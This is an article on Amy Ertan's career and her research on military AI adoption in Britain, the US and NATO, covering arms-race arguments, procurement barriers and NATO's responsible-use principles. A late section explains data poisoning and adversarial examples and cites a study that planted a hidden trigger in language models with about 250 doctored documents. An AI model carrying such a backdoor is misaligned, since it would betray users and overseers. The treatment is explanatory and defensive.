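# Amy Ertan: career and research on artificial intelligence in defence

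## Career: from Royal Holloway to NATO Headquarters

Amy Ertan is a British-trained security researcher who studied how armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI) and later became a cyber policy officer at NATO Headquarters in Brussels. While working on her doctorate at Royal Holloway, University of London, she held research posts at Harvard University and at a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Her work is of interest largely because of where she did it, as she interviewed policy and defence experts in Britain, the United States and NATO about military AI partly while attached to a military research centre herself.

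Her subject has since become pressing for NATO. DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026), in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says*, reported that the alliance now uses AI to search its own systems for weaknesses, and that Canadian and American officials are dealing with intrusions that involve AI.

### Military AI and offensive cyber operations

Military AI means AI that armed forces use for any purpose. The term covers weapons, which attract most of the attention, as well as software that sorts surveillance images, forecasts which spare parts a unit will need, or suggests courses of action to a commander. RUSI's *AI Technologies and National Security*, a briefing from a London defence think tank, treats AI as a collection of capabilities rather than one technology, with uses including cyber security, predictive analysis and autonomous systems. This breadth makes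 policy harder to write, because a rule written for autonomous weapons may make little sense for a logistics program, even if both use the same kind of machine learning.

The Tallinn centre where Ertan worked trains people for both defensive and offensive cyber operations, in separate annual exercises. Defensive operations keep intruders out of one's own network. An offensive operation is an action in or through computer networks meant to disrupt, degrade or destroy an adversary's systems or data, such as disabling the software that runs an enemy's air defence radar. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Centres of Excellence* (2023) explains that Locked Shields tests defensive operations and digital forensics (working out afterwards what an intruder did), and that 38 countries took part in April 2023. Crossed Swords, planned for that December with 21 countries, was to practise offensive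 cyber operations together with physical military ones.

### Oxford, Barclays and the doctoral programme

Ertan received an upper second-class degree in philosophy, politics and economics from St Hugh's College, Oxford, in September 2014, according to Royal Holloway. She then completed a graduate scheme at the bank Barclays. In *Post-PhD thoughts on the Cyber Security field*, a 2023 article for her doctoral programme's blog, she recalls applying to the programme as a "disillusioned city worker" who hoped to become a "technical cyber security wizard". She expected to work in governance or incident response (containing attacks and repairing the damage) because those were the only cyber security jobs she knew of.

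In 2017, Ertan entered Royal Holloway's Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) in cyber security. The British government funded two such centres after launching its National Cyber Security Strategy in 2011, when the country was short of people with cyber security skills. Royal Holloway's centre opened in 2013 and took in about ten students a year for a four-year PhD. By May 2020 it had recruited seven cohorts, two of which had graduated.

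Royal Holloway's *Training the cyber security leaders of tomorrow* (2020) describes how the centre works. In the first year, computer scientists and mathematicians take the same training as sociologists, psychologists, economists and geographers. They study firewalls, encryption and securitisation theory, which concerns how political leaders come to treat an issue as a matter of security. In group exercises, they analyse national cyber security strategies or work through a crisis in a simulated boardroom. They then spend three years researching a single topic. The centre also expects each student to do an internship with a partner organisation. Past hosts include Amazon Web Services, the Cabinet Office and SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters for operations.

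During that first year, Ertan moved away from her original plan after encountering war studies, geography, the philosophy of information, and feminist and critical approaches to security. She settled on military AI, a topic with technical, operational and strategic difficulties. Her supervisors were Keith Martin and Rikke Bjerg Jensen, whom Royal Holloway's *Centre for Doctoral Training in Cyber Security for the Everyday* lists as its director and deputy director.

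In February 2018, Ertan and three fellow Royal Holloway students won the first British edition of the Cyber 9/12 Student Challenge, a cyber policy contest that the Atlantic Council, an international affairs think tank, held at the BT Tower in London. Two of her teammates had trained in mathematics and one in psychology. The fifteen teams, two of them made up of working professionals, received a series of intelligence reports on a fictional crisis involving a cyberattack on an airport, suspicious trading in aviation shares, and botnets (networks of machines or accounts under a single hidden controller). Each team had to present three policy options to a panel of judges and defend them.

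In their account of the contest, published by the Atlantic Council, the team said they wanted to confirm who was behind the attacks and have an apolitical spokesperson from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, keep the public informed. They also proposed that an intelligence agency carry out a retaliatory cyberattack on the country responsible. Two years after recommending this offensive operation in the game, Ertan co-founded the Offensive Cyber Working Group, an academic network that she helped to lead from 2020 to 2022. In Royal Holloway's *Cyber security students scoop national prize* (2018), she attributed the win partly to the team's mixed backgrounds and said it was encouraging to hear senior people from government and industry support interdisciplinary thinking.

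She also worked in industry throughout. By March 2018 she was a part-time strategic threat intelligence analyst. Such analysts judge who is likely to attack an organisation, and why, so that its managers can plan. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amy Ertan*, she later designed scenarios for The CyberFish Company, which trains people in crisis management. She holds the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) qualification, a broad credential for security practitioners, and the threat intelligence analyst certificate of CREST, an industry body.

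### Fellowships in Rio de Janeiro and at Harvard

Her first fellowship abroad was in data protection. The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), a Brazilian research institute, ran it with the British embassy so that participants could compare European and Brazilian practice. Royal Holloway's record lists the fellowship as lasting from July 2019 to July 2020, but ITS Rio's *UK-Brazil Data Protection Fellowship* describes a six-week programme. She also lectured at the institute on oversight mechanisms for AI-enabled technology.

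In July 2020 she became a predoctoral fellow at the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, Harvard Kennedy School's main centre for research on international security. The centre aims to produce research that policymakers can use and to train future leaders and scholars, and it brings academics together with people from government, the military and business. Ertan belonged to its Cyber Project, which, according to the centre, "investigates how developments in the field of cybersecurity will shape international conflict".

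The fellowship was non-resident and ran until July 2022. The Belfer Center's *Announcing the 2021-2022 Cyber Project Non-Resident Fellows* lists her among the returning fellows, along with the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Chris Krebs, a former director of the US government's cyber security agency, held a senior fellowship in the same project.

The Belfer Center's *Amy Ertan*, a profile from her time there, lists three research topics: how states use AI in national security, how AI development feeds into military strategy, and which controls would best ensure responsible use of "weaponized AI". The third concerns how such systems should be governed, on the assumption that armed forces will have them. She interviewed experts and used a form of ethnography in which the researcher observes a community's practices by taking part in them. She also sat on the advisory board of We and AI, a British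 advocacy organisation, at the time.

### The cyber defence centre in Tallinn

Ertan became a visiting scholar at the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn on 16 August 2020, six weeks into the Harvard fellowship, and held the post until July 2021. She later worked for the centre as a researcher on cyber strategy. In 2021, she and Maggie Gray completed a report on military AI in NATO countries.

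Estonia had proposed the centre in 2004, soon after joining the alliance. The idea became more urgent in 2007, when politically motivated cyberattacks hit the country, and Estonia and six other states founded the CCDCOE in May 2008. Its staff carry out research, training and exercises in technology, strategy, operations and law. Outside military circles, the centre is best known for the Tallinn Manual, a study by legal scholars of how existing international law applies to cyber operations. The second edition, published in 2017, extended the analysis to everyday incidents that fall short of armed conflict. According to CCDCOE's *Our mission & vision*, the centre had 39 member nations by 2026, some of them outside NATO.

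NATO accredits the CCDCOE, and its Allied Command Transformation reassesses the centre from time to time, but the centre is not part of the alliance's command structure. According to NATO's *Centres of Excellence*, the alliance does not directly fund any of the thirty bodies of this type. The member nations supply the money and staff, and a steering committee, on which each sponsoring nation has one vote, approves the budget and yearly programme of work. Ertan wrote in Tallinn as a researcher at an accredited centre, so her work there is not a statement of NATO policy.

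She finished her doctorate while holding these posts. She submitted her thesis, *Exploring the Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Contexts*, in early May 2022, passed the oral examination soon afterwards, and received the degree on 1 October 2022.

### NATO Headquarters

Ertan moved from Tallinn to Brussels within a year or so of submitting her thesis. Her entry in Royal Holloway's *CDT alumni*, written after she submitted it, still lists her at the CCDCOE. By the time of her 2023 article, she was Cyber and Hybrid Policy Officer at NATO Headquarters. NATO uses "hybrid" for hostile activity that mixes military and non-military means, such as sabotage or disinformation alongside cyberattacks.

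In that post she "supports the development of cyber policies and initiatives across the Alliance", according to William & Mary's *Amy Ertan*, an undated university profile. Her title matches the name of the Cyber and Hybrid Policy Section, part of NATO's International Staff. The section's head leads the development and implementation of cyber defence policy across the alliance, according to CERIS's *Christian-Marc Lifländer*, a biography of an official who has held that role.

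An officer in such a job prepares decisions for others to make. NATO has worked by consensus since its foundation in 1949. In the North Atlantic Council, its main political body, and in the committees below it, members do not vote but consult until they reach a text that all of them can accept, and sometimes they agree to disagree. A single government can therefore hold up a policy on military AI. Ertan's own publications since she joined the staff, such as a book chapter, are not NATO positions, because those require the agreement of every member state.

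Her own 2023 article is the last firm confirmation that she held the post. Other profiles are more out of date; Royal Holloway's research database, for instance, still lists her as a doctoral candidate. Her title may also have changed since 2023. NATO now has an Assistant Secretary General for Cyber and Digital Transformation instead of one for Innovation, Hybrid and Cyber, and such changes often alter job titles lower down.

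### Her view of what research gives policymakers

In the 2023 article, Ertan also argues that policymakers who shape cyber defence "benefit heavily from academia's contributions". In her view, researchers supply strategic and conceptual insight as well as new technology. By this insight she seems to mean ways of framing a threat and of working out what a state wants to achieve when it responds. She adds that staying in contact with academics makes her better at her own job, and she names the Hague programme on international security, where she has held a fellowship, and the European Cyber Conflict Research Initiative.

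The piece calls for some caution because she wrote it partly to encourage students to apply to programmes like hers. It gives no example of research changing a policy. Its better evidence comes from her own career. She took part in fellowships in Brazil, the United States, Lithuania and Estonia, did side projects on British cyber policy and the human aspects of security, and found that this work "remains very relevant" after she moved to an intergovernmental organisation. She also mentions "painful writer's block" during her doctorate.

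She kept publishing after the move, on cyber operations in the war in Ukraine and on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Two more chapters, both drawing on the thesis, were awaiting publication when she wrote the article.

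## Doctoral thesis: the security implications of military AI

Ertan's doctoral thesis, *Exploring the Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Contexts*, examined how Britain, the United States and NATO were adopting military AI and what this meant for security, including how it might make countries less safe. She found technical, organisational and strategic problems, and concluded that international military organisations could help countries agree on how to use the technology.

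Royal Holloway's *Strife Blog Offensive Cyber Series* (2021), the record of an interview Ertan gave while writing her thesis, describes the thesis's subject as the "unforeseen and unintended" security consequences of military AI. Armies that buy AI systems in good faith without foreseeing what will go wrong concerned her more than deliberate misuse.

### Settings, methods and interviewees

Britain and the United States run armed forces and buy equipment for them. NATO's members keep their own forces, and the alliance sets technical standards, improves information sharing and supports joint projects, as Herzog and Kunertova (2024) explain in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*. Findings about British or American procurement therefore don't apply exactly to NATO.

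Ertan seems to have added NATO to the comparison late. In *The Security Implications of AI-Enabled Technology in the Military*, a three-minute talk from December 2020, she described her research as dealing with Britain and the United States in particular. She had started at the cyber defence centre in Tallinn less than four months earlier.

Ertan drew on unclassified policy documents and research literature, observation, and interviews with experts. She later presented the interviews at a Harvard seminar, together with the report on NATO countries by Gray and Ertan (2021). The Belfer Center's seminar announcement, *Approaching Artificial Intelligence in Military Contexts*, describes the interviewees as current and former military, technical and policy experts. Ertan asked them about technical security problems, hype, the role of private companies, and how states perceive an AI "arms race".

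These methods suit a subject on which governments publish a good deal but not everything. A strategy paper shows what a ministry wants the public to know, and an interview can reveal whether the people who must carry out the strategy believe in it. Neither shows how well the systems work. Armed forces usually keep test results, failure rates and targeting procedures secret, and serving officers who know them cannot share them with a doctoral student. Former officials may speak more freely, but only about the period when they served. Interviewees who work on defence technology also have some reason to think it important.

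Ertan does not state in her abstract how many people she interviewed or how she chose them. She reports a "growing awareness" among practitioners and policy experts that states must adopt AI, but the abstract leaves unclear how many of them said so or whether anyone disagreed. Interviews from a single period also could not show on their own that this awareness was growing. Dated policy documents are better evidence of a trend. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), an important document, came too late for most of her research. It appeared on 15 June, several weeks after she had submitted the thesis.

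### Technical and organisational problems

Ertan lists cyber security and data protection under the technical heading. A system that learns from data gives intruders an extra target, since anyone who can tamper with the data may change how the system behaves without touching its code. Such systems also make data protection harder. To train and run them, armed forces combine records they might otherwise keep apart, so one breach can expose them all.

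The organisational problems are barriers to procurement, the culture of military innovation, and a lack of knowledge about AI. They are less dramatic than a hacked weapon but can do as much damage. If a ministry buys software on the timetable it uses for warships, the product may be out of date on delivery. Officials who know little about machine learning will struggle to question a supplier's claims, and commanders who have never seen a system fail may rely on it in conditions it was not designed for.

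Herzog and Kunertova, who interviewed senior officials in Brussels, describe a similar gap between inventing a technology and putting it to use. Inflexible command, obsolete doctrine or poor training can hold back a new system. They also found that defence ministries are short of staff who understand software well enough to judge what to buy, and young engineers in places like Silicon Valley are often reluctant to work on military projects. In October 2022, a group of robotics companies that included Boston Dynamics pledged not to weaponise their products, and NATO officials began to think about how to improve the alliance's reputation with such firms.

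Later evidence supports Ertan more clearly on this point than on any other. In the month she submitted her thesis, Nurkin and Konaev (2022), in *Eye to eye in AI*, named bureaucracy, acquisition processes and organisational culture as the main barriers in the United States. Britain had similar trouble three years later. APPG AI's *AI in Military and Defence* (2026), the record of a September 2025 parliamentary evidence session, concludes that the country already has the innovation and asks whether it can "industrialise" it fast enough. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *How Can AI Be Deployed Ethically in the Defence Sector?*, the ethicist Mariarosaria Taddeo and the retired general Sir Chris Deverell discuss complex procurement and regulatory uncertainty as reasons for slow adoption.

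The closest match in method is the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), a study of British battlefield command based on literature and interviews with defence practitioners, lawyers and people leading AI adoption. It adds legal accountability to the list of difficulties and predicts that the adoption of AI in command posts will not be linear. The agreement between these sources carries some weight, though several of them draw on the same professional community that Ertan interviewed.

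Britain's 2025 strategic defence review called for armed forces "ten times more lethal" and included £1 billion for digital targeting, so a lack of political will does not explain the delays. In *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity of the military*, Schwarz objects to the plan itself. She sees the danger in what the armed forces will do with AI once they have it, whereas the concern at the parliamentary session was that they would get it too late. Ertan's thesis covers both concerns.

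### Speed and human oversight

One strategic problem Ertan describes is that warfare could become so fast that people may not have time to understand or interfere with processes that AI runs. This could happen without anyone deciding to remove human control. If software uses surveillance data to suggest targets faster than a human staff could find them, the officers who approve targets become the bottleneck, and their commander may press them to work faster. With less time for each decision, they are less likely to catch an error and more likely to show automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgement. Johnson warns in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* that this bias, together with the faster tempo, can undermine people's capacity for moral judgement. If both sides use such systems, each may react to the other's moves before either government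 knows what has happened.

The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 is the obvious test. In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the journalist Katrina Manson reports that US Central Command said it struck a thousand targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. The total had reached about 12,000 by the time she spoke. The command has confirmed that it uses a variety of AI tools but has not named the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's software for finding and tracking targets. Manson says the United States is using Maven in combat on an unprecedented scale.

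WiredGov's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026) calls the first day's tempo impossible for humans alone. Manson is more careful, noting that AI need not be the reason for it. Her caution seems right, because an air force can spend months preparing a target list before a war starts, so the rate of bombing is weak evidence of how long anyone spent on each decision. Testing Ertan's claim properly would require knowing how many targets AI suggested, how long officers took to review them, and how many they rejected, but these details are mostly secret. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, treat even which decisions the military has automated as an open question. The campaign shows that AI now supports targeting in a war fought at high speed, but not that the people in charge had too little time to think, which was Ertan's worry.

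Faster warfare might also turn a crisis into a war by accident. At a workshop described by the Atlantic Council, experts considered a fictional attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones. They concluded that military AI can worsen conditions that already make accidents and inadvertent escalation likely. They did not think AI made the use of tailored nuclear weapons more likely, because the choice of target, the damage and the casualties matter more than whether AI was involved.

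### The arms-race argument

Ertan also wanted to know what drives armed forces to innovate, and fear of falling behind is one answer. The argument that this fear makes military AI less safe runs as follows:

1. A government believes that a rival will gain a military advantage from AI.
2. It adopts AI early, because falling behind looks more dangerous than using an imperfect system.
3. Testing and oversight take time, so officials cut them short.
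4. The rival notices the new systems, decides that it too is in a race, and hurries in turn.

This works as long as the government believes that its rival is ahead or soon will be, whether or not that is true. Leaders have encouraged the belief. Herzog and Kunertova note that Vladimir Putin has predicted that whoever comes first in AI will rule the world.

Ertan's interviews are mainly relevant to the second step. She reports that defence practitioners and policy experts increasingly think states must adopt AI to gain or keep an advantage over adversaries. She calls these advantages "perceived" and puts "AI arms race" in quotation marks, which suggests that she is reporting this belief, not endorsing it. She herself argues that military AI brings significant problems, and that behaviour driven by talk of a race may widen capability gaps between states.

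The third step has the least support. In the 2020 talk, she said that her work explored the tension between world leaders' talk of a race and research on the dangers of using AI "without sufficient validation and oversight". That is a good reason to suspect a link, but neither the talk's abstract nor the thesis abstract describes a ministry shortening a test because of what a rival was doing. Her organisational findings even suggest the opposite, since slow procurement delays the systems that a race would hurry into service. Russian and Chinese officials may reason in the same way, but her interviews were only about Britain, the United States and NATO, so they cannot establish this.

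Some specialists reject the phrase "arms race" altogether. It usually means a contest to build more or better weapons of a certain kind, such as battleships or missiles, which each side can count. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. According to ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, it affects national power both directly and indirectly. A country that uses AI well in its factories might therefore gain more than one that puts it in drones.

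Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, makes a related objection to describing AI competition as an arms race. He told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the American defence budget, less than one would expect in an arms race. He prefers the term "adoption competition", in which militaries compete to change their habits enough to use the technology. He also told the Carnegie Council that private companies are driving AI, whereas governments led the space race.

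The objection is strong against the name but weaker against the argument. The budget figure is low partly because companies pay for so much of the development, and an army that competes to adopt a technology has the same motive to skimp on testing as one that competes to build it. Scharre's version may fit Ertan's evidence better than the one she examined, because it puts organisational culture, where her findings are strongest, at the centre of the contest. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, treats AI as a family of general-purpose technologies but still warns that a race for its most advanced forms could threaten peace.

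Hype also feeds the belief that starts this sequence. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) finds a lot of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence, especially among people who work in AI. If governments overestimate what their rivals will gain, better information could slow them down even without an agreement.

The widening gaps that Ertan feared are visible among allies as well as between enemies. According to Herzog and Kunertova, the United States spends several times more each year on emerging technology than all of Europe. Allies with very different equipment may find it hard to fight together. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) describes export controls on advanced chips and the cost of building a national AI model as prohibitive for smaller states. But Google, Meta and OpenAI have dropped their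 early bans on military use, and a small state can now license a model that it could not build. Licensing narrows the gap in capability but leaves the state dependent on a foreign company.

### From civilian life to NATO: the case for norms

Ertan proposed responding to these problems by developing norms, both in her 2020 talk and in the thesis, though her reasons changed in emphasis. Norms here are shared expectations about acceptable conduct, which need not be legally binding. In the talk, she called the task urgent because military technology tends to spread into civilian life, citing drones and facial recognition as recent examples. She argued that the limits armed forces accept now would set a precedent for later uses, including domestic ones. She also mentioned industry frameworks alongside international norms. In the thesis abstract, she argues for developing norms and common approaches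 through international military organisations, and examines NATO's chances of doing so.

The earlier argument holds up less well today. Much of the AI that now interests armed forces comes from companies that first built it for civilians, so the technology often moves in the opposite direction from the one she described. A norm that NATO members adopt will not shape a commercial model during development, but it could still have some effect if armed forces refuse to buy systems that do not meet it.

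NATO has advantages as a forum. European and North American officials meet there every day, and the alliance has long experience of writing technical standards that let its members' forces work together. Herzog and Kunertova found that experts in Brussels expect member states' investment to steer military technology towards democratic values and human rights. *NATO and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a book chapter Ertan wrote with a co-author, also discusses the alliance as a facilitator of consensus. NATO's principles of responsible use, which the next part of her work covers in more detail, already give members a common baseline.

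*Navigating the AI frontier*, an article on the lessons of the war in Ukraine, argues that strong regulation of military AI is unlikely anywhere and least likely through formal organisations such as NATO, partly because the war has blurred the line between military and civilian technology. This does not refute Ertan's claim, since she asks for norms and common approaches, which require less of governments than strong regulation. Herzog and Kunertova raise more practical difficulties. NATO members disagree about how to deal with China, they invest in new technology at very different rates, and the alliance would have to overhaul many of its bureaucratic habits to lead in this field.

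A norm among allies also does not address the first step of the arms-race argument. Russia and China are not NATO members and have no part in writing the norm, so NATO countries could agree to test their systems thoroughly and still fear that a rival will not. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024) discusses allied efforts alongside wider ones by governments and international bodies. Russia and China do have seats at the United Nations General Assembly, though agreement is harder to reach there than among allies.

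## The 2021 report on military AI in NATO countries

Ertan wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in the Military* (2021) with Maggie Gray, a Stanford University student who was then a research intern at the CCDCOE. The report covers all 30 countries that belonged to NATO at the time. Gray and Ertan found that military AI was at an early stage in most of them, and that there was a wide gap between the few members investing heavily in it and the rest.

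Most earlier research on how armed forces use AI covered the United States, China and Russia. In their abstract, Gray and Ertan describe their report as the first academic work to focus on NATO countries.

### Sources

The report describes the situation in January 2021, although it came out that December. It is 96 pages long and has a main text and an appendix of country profiles. Each profile covers the country's AI strategy and then its vehicles, weapons, data analysis and logistics. Gray and Ertan drew on government strategies, military doctrine, research institutes, the trade press and manufacturers' websites. They also held unclassified interviews with NATO staff between September and December 2020, but they don't name these experts or say how many they interviewed.

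Public sources reveal some kinds of AI better than others. Software that sorts intercepted signals is much easier to keep secret than a new ship, which a navy can hardly hide and its builder will want to advertise. In 24 of the 30 profiles, the entry for data analytics is "N/A", which may reflect secrecy as much as a lack of such tools. The authors acknowledge that many states will be hiding the details of their investment.

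### First-wave and second-wave AI

Gray and Ertan use a broad definition from NATO's Science and Technology Organisation, under which AI is a machine's ability to do things that normally take human intelligence. The definition covers two quite different technologies.

First-wave AI follows rules that human experts have written, usually in the form "if this, then that". An air defence computer might treat an object as a missile if it approaches above a certain speed and sends no friendly signal. Such a system can't learn from experience or reason about situations its designers left out. Second-wave AI, which includes machine learning and deep learning, learns statistical patterns from data. One example in the report is a drone that can recognise a mobile base for intercontinental missiles because engineers trained its software on labelled photographs of such bases.

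NATO's Allied Command Transformation distinguishes automated functions from autonomous ones, though neither needs human intervention. An automated function works with fixed inputs, rules and outputs, which makes its behaviour largely predictable. The behaviour of an autonomous function depends on how the program interacts with its surroundings, and it may adapt to something unexpected.

The report doesn't keep strictly to this distinction. It generally uses "autonomous" for machines that move and react in the physical world, most of them first-wave, and "AI" for second-wave software. For individual products it uses the manufacturer's term, so it calls the MAST-9 boat autonomous because L3Harris does. A footnote acknowledges that "automated" would often be more accurate.

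NATO allies define autonomous weapons differently, so two of them could sign the same ban and give up different weapons. In the appendix, Gray and Ertan explain that Britain reserves "autonomous" for systems that can understand a commander's higher-level intent. It could therefore say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, while BAE Systems was working on Taranis, a combat drone that others described as autonomous. The German army's definition of lethal autonomous weapons covers only weapons mainly intended to apply lethal force against people, which excludes missile defences.

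### Four categories of use

Gray and Ertan sort what they found into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Usual technology |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | Underwater mine-hunters, surveillance drones, and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it | Mostly first-wave |
| Air and missile defences, missiles and aircraft | The American Patriot and Aegis defences; Britain's Brimstone missile, which finds its own target within an assigned area; the F-35 fighter | Mostly first-wave, with second-wave software in newer aircraft |
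| Data analytics | Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse drone footage; France's TALIOS targeting system | Mostly second-wave |
| Logistics and personnel management | Spain's Soprene project, which predicts when ships will need maintenance | Mostly second-wave |

Most of the systems are vehicles or weapons, the two categories with the oldest technology. The most widespread is the RQ-11 Raven, a small American surveillance drone that twelve members used. It has been in service since the early 2000s and can fly itself, often along a preprogrammed route.

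### The counts

According to Gray and Ertan, 23 of NATO's 30 members had a national AI strategy. Only the United States and France had published a separate military one, though the Netherlands and Hungary were writing theirs and the German army had its own for land forces. Twenty-five members used some AI-enabled or autonomous system. The exceptions were Albania, Luxembourg, Montenegro, Slovakia and Slovenia.

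The figure of 23 is slightly too high. The main text lists Bulgaria both as having a strategy and as still writing one. According to the appendix, Bulgaria published its strategy in December 2020, so the second listing was probably meant to be Greece. The appendix also lists Slovakia as having no AI strategy, which reduces the count to 22, and dates Turkey's strategy to August 2021, so the count in January was 21.

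The strategies' omissions matter more than these errors. According to the profiles, 14 of the 22 strategies, including the British and American ones, do not mention military uses. The United States, the alliance's largest investor, put its military plans in a different document, so a national AI strategy is a poor guide to how seriously a country takes military AI.

The broad definition has more effect on the figure of 25, because it admits missile defences that are decades old. Aegis dates from the 1980s, and Patriot has been in use since the early 1990s. Four countries qualify on the strength of one system each:

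- Croatia has two underwater drones, a gift from the United States.
- Iceland, which has no army, has its coast guard's underwater vehicles.
- Lithuania has an air defence system with some autonomous functions.
- North Macedonia has the Raven.

The tables also mix equipment in service with prototypes and future deliveries. They credit Belgium with F-35s that it did not expect until 2024 and with a drone that it had retired in 2020.

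A count of members using second-wave AI would be much lower. The table of data analytics programmes lists only France, Spain and the United States, though a few other countries had learning systems in other areas, such as Turkey's KARGU attack drone. The report doesn't give enough detail to work out the exact number, because the authors rely on other people's descriptions of each system and don't examine the technology. The figure of 25 is a fair estimate of how many members had equipment that could do something without an operator, but a poor guide to how many used AI in today's sense.

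### Brittleness, poisoned data and adversarial examples

Armed forces want AI because it can outperform people at some tasks, works faster, and can take over dull or dangerous jobs such as clearing mines. Gray and Ertan illustrate its promise with a simulated dogfight in August 2020 in which an AI-controlled F-16 beat a human pilot 5–0. They credit the program to DeepMind, Google's AI company, but Heron Systems, a small American firm, appears to have built it.

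They then explain why success in a simulation may not carry over to a war. AI systems are brittle, meaning they work only in conditions close to those their designers or training data covered, and can fail badly in a slightly different environment. Armed forces also struggle to collect enough data for second-wave systems, because wars are rare and records of them are usually secret. Engineers may have to train these systems on simulations, which can misrepresent real combat.

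An enemy can also attack the training data. This is called data poisoning, and it involves corrupting the data so that the system learns the wrong thing. A hacker or an insider could replace files, or an enemy could behave misleadingly for months to set a false pattern. Gray and Ertan cite a 2017 experiment in which corrupting 3 per cent of the data raised an algorithm's error rate from 12 to 23 per cent. The algorithm sorted film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. The same researchers found two sets of images much harder to poison, so the experiment does not show that a small amount of bad data usually does such great damage.

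Adversarial examples work on a system that has finished learning. The attacker alters an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, and the system misidentifies it. In one well-known case, researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and the software identified it as a gibbon with over 99 per cent certainty. An army might make small physical changes to its vehicles so that enemy software no longer recognised them.

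Engineers have better defences today, but none works against every attack. In adversarial training, the standard method, they show a model doctored inputs together with the right answers while it learns. This makes the model more resistant to similar tampering, but often less accurate on ordinary inputs, and a new kind of trick may still work. With other methods, engineers can prove mathematically that small changes to an image will not affect the model's answer, but an enemy can make larger changes, such as covering a tank with netting.

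The 3 per cent figure may understate the threat from poisoning. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 doctored documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models of very different sizes. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and subtler sabotage may be harder. Still, the result suggests that a large training set alone offers little protection.

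### The Patriot shootdowns

The report's main military example is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within days. One battery misidentified a British fighter as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, partly because the signal that marks an aircraft as friendly was not on. Another battery falsely detected a ballistic missile and destroyed an American fighter. Gray and Ertan write that both systems were in automatic mode, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that operators approved the attack on the British jet.

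The 2021 report treats the incidents as evidence of brittleness and automation bias. An army investigation found that Patriot crews had a culture of trusting the system without question. In flight simulators, pilots with a good but imperfect autopilot made more mistakes, and some followed a computer's prompt even when it went against their training. Keeping a person in charge of the final decision is therefore only a partial safeguard. NATO C2COE (2025), an alliance-accredited centre for command and control, still treats where a human must remain involved as an open question.

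Data poisoning and adversarial examples are mainly problems for systems that learn. Patriot is a first-wave system, so the shootdowns are not evidence about either. Most of the equipment in the report was also first-wave. Its more technical warnings were about systems that few NATO members had in 2021, and those warnings have become more relevant as second-wave AI has spread.

### What NATO can and cannot do

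In *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation*, written in 2020, Hill warned that NATO had no agreed policy on AI and that disagreements could hamper cooperation among allies. NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021, after Gray and Ertan had written most of their report. It aims to encourage responsible use, speed up adoption, support innovation and defend against hostile uses of AI. It also contains six principles of responsible use:

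- **Lawfulness:** allies develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** identifiable people answer for what a system does.
- **Explainability and traceability:** people can understand a system well enough to review how it works.
- **Reliability:** each system has a defined purpose, and its users test whether it is safe and secure for that purpose.
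- **Governability:** operators can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.
- **Bias mitigation:** developers try to reduce unintended bias in the software and its data.

According to NATO, the principles apply to every type of AI and serve as a baseline, since some allies already have their own. The Pentagon adopted five principles in February 2020 (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable), and all five have close counterparts in NATO's list.

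Gray and Ertan doubt that NATO will drive its members' work on military AI. It can't order them to follow a strategy, and its consensus rule slows decisions. Members also hesitate to share sensitive information with all their allies, because doing so might give away an advantage or reveal a weakness. They think NATO can do more by hosting discussions and setting technical standards, for which it already has the world's largest military standardisation body.

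Gray and Ertan expect interoperability problems to get worse if each NATO member develops AI alone. Without common standards, one country's drones may classify vehicles in a way that another country's software can't read, and a joint headquarters will struggle to combine their reports. Gray and Ertan also fear that members with little AI will be less able to respond in a faster war.

Members had so far preferred to work in small groups. Estonia was developing an unmanned ground vehicle with several partners, though Lithuania stayed out because of the cost. France, Germany and Spain were designing a fighter aircraft together. The United States had set up an AI Partnership for Defense with six NATO members and six other countries. France wanted to be self-reliant, and wrote in its military AI strategy that it "cannot resign itself to being dependent on technologies over which it has no control".

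The authors argue that wider cooperation could let members pool scarce data and experts, and make their systems compatible from the start. This is sensible, but the authors also describe members' reluctance to share. Pooling also creates a security risk that the authors don't discuss. If 30 countries train their systems on the same data, an enemy who corrupts it once may affect all of them. A common standard for testing data would be easier to agree on, and each member could keep its own records.

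### Two catastrophes

In their conclusion, Gray and Ertan warn that falling behind Russia and China could be catastrophic if AI lives up to expectations. They also write that any failure in a military AI system could have catastrophic consequences. The same conflict between speed and testing underlies the arms-race argument in Ertan's thesis.

The report's recommendations only partly resolve the conflict between developing AI quickly and testing it thoroughly. It recommends that NATO help its members cooperate and that armed forces consider security when developing AI. Cooperation would help with both speed and testing if allies shared test results and spent less time repeating the same work. But the report doesn't specify how reliable a system must be before an army uses it, or whether a government that can't have both should prioritize speed or thorough testing.

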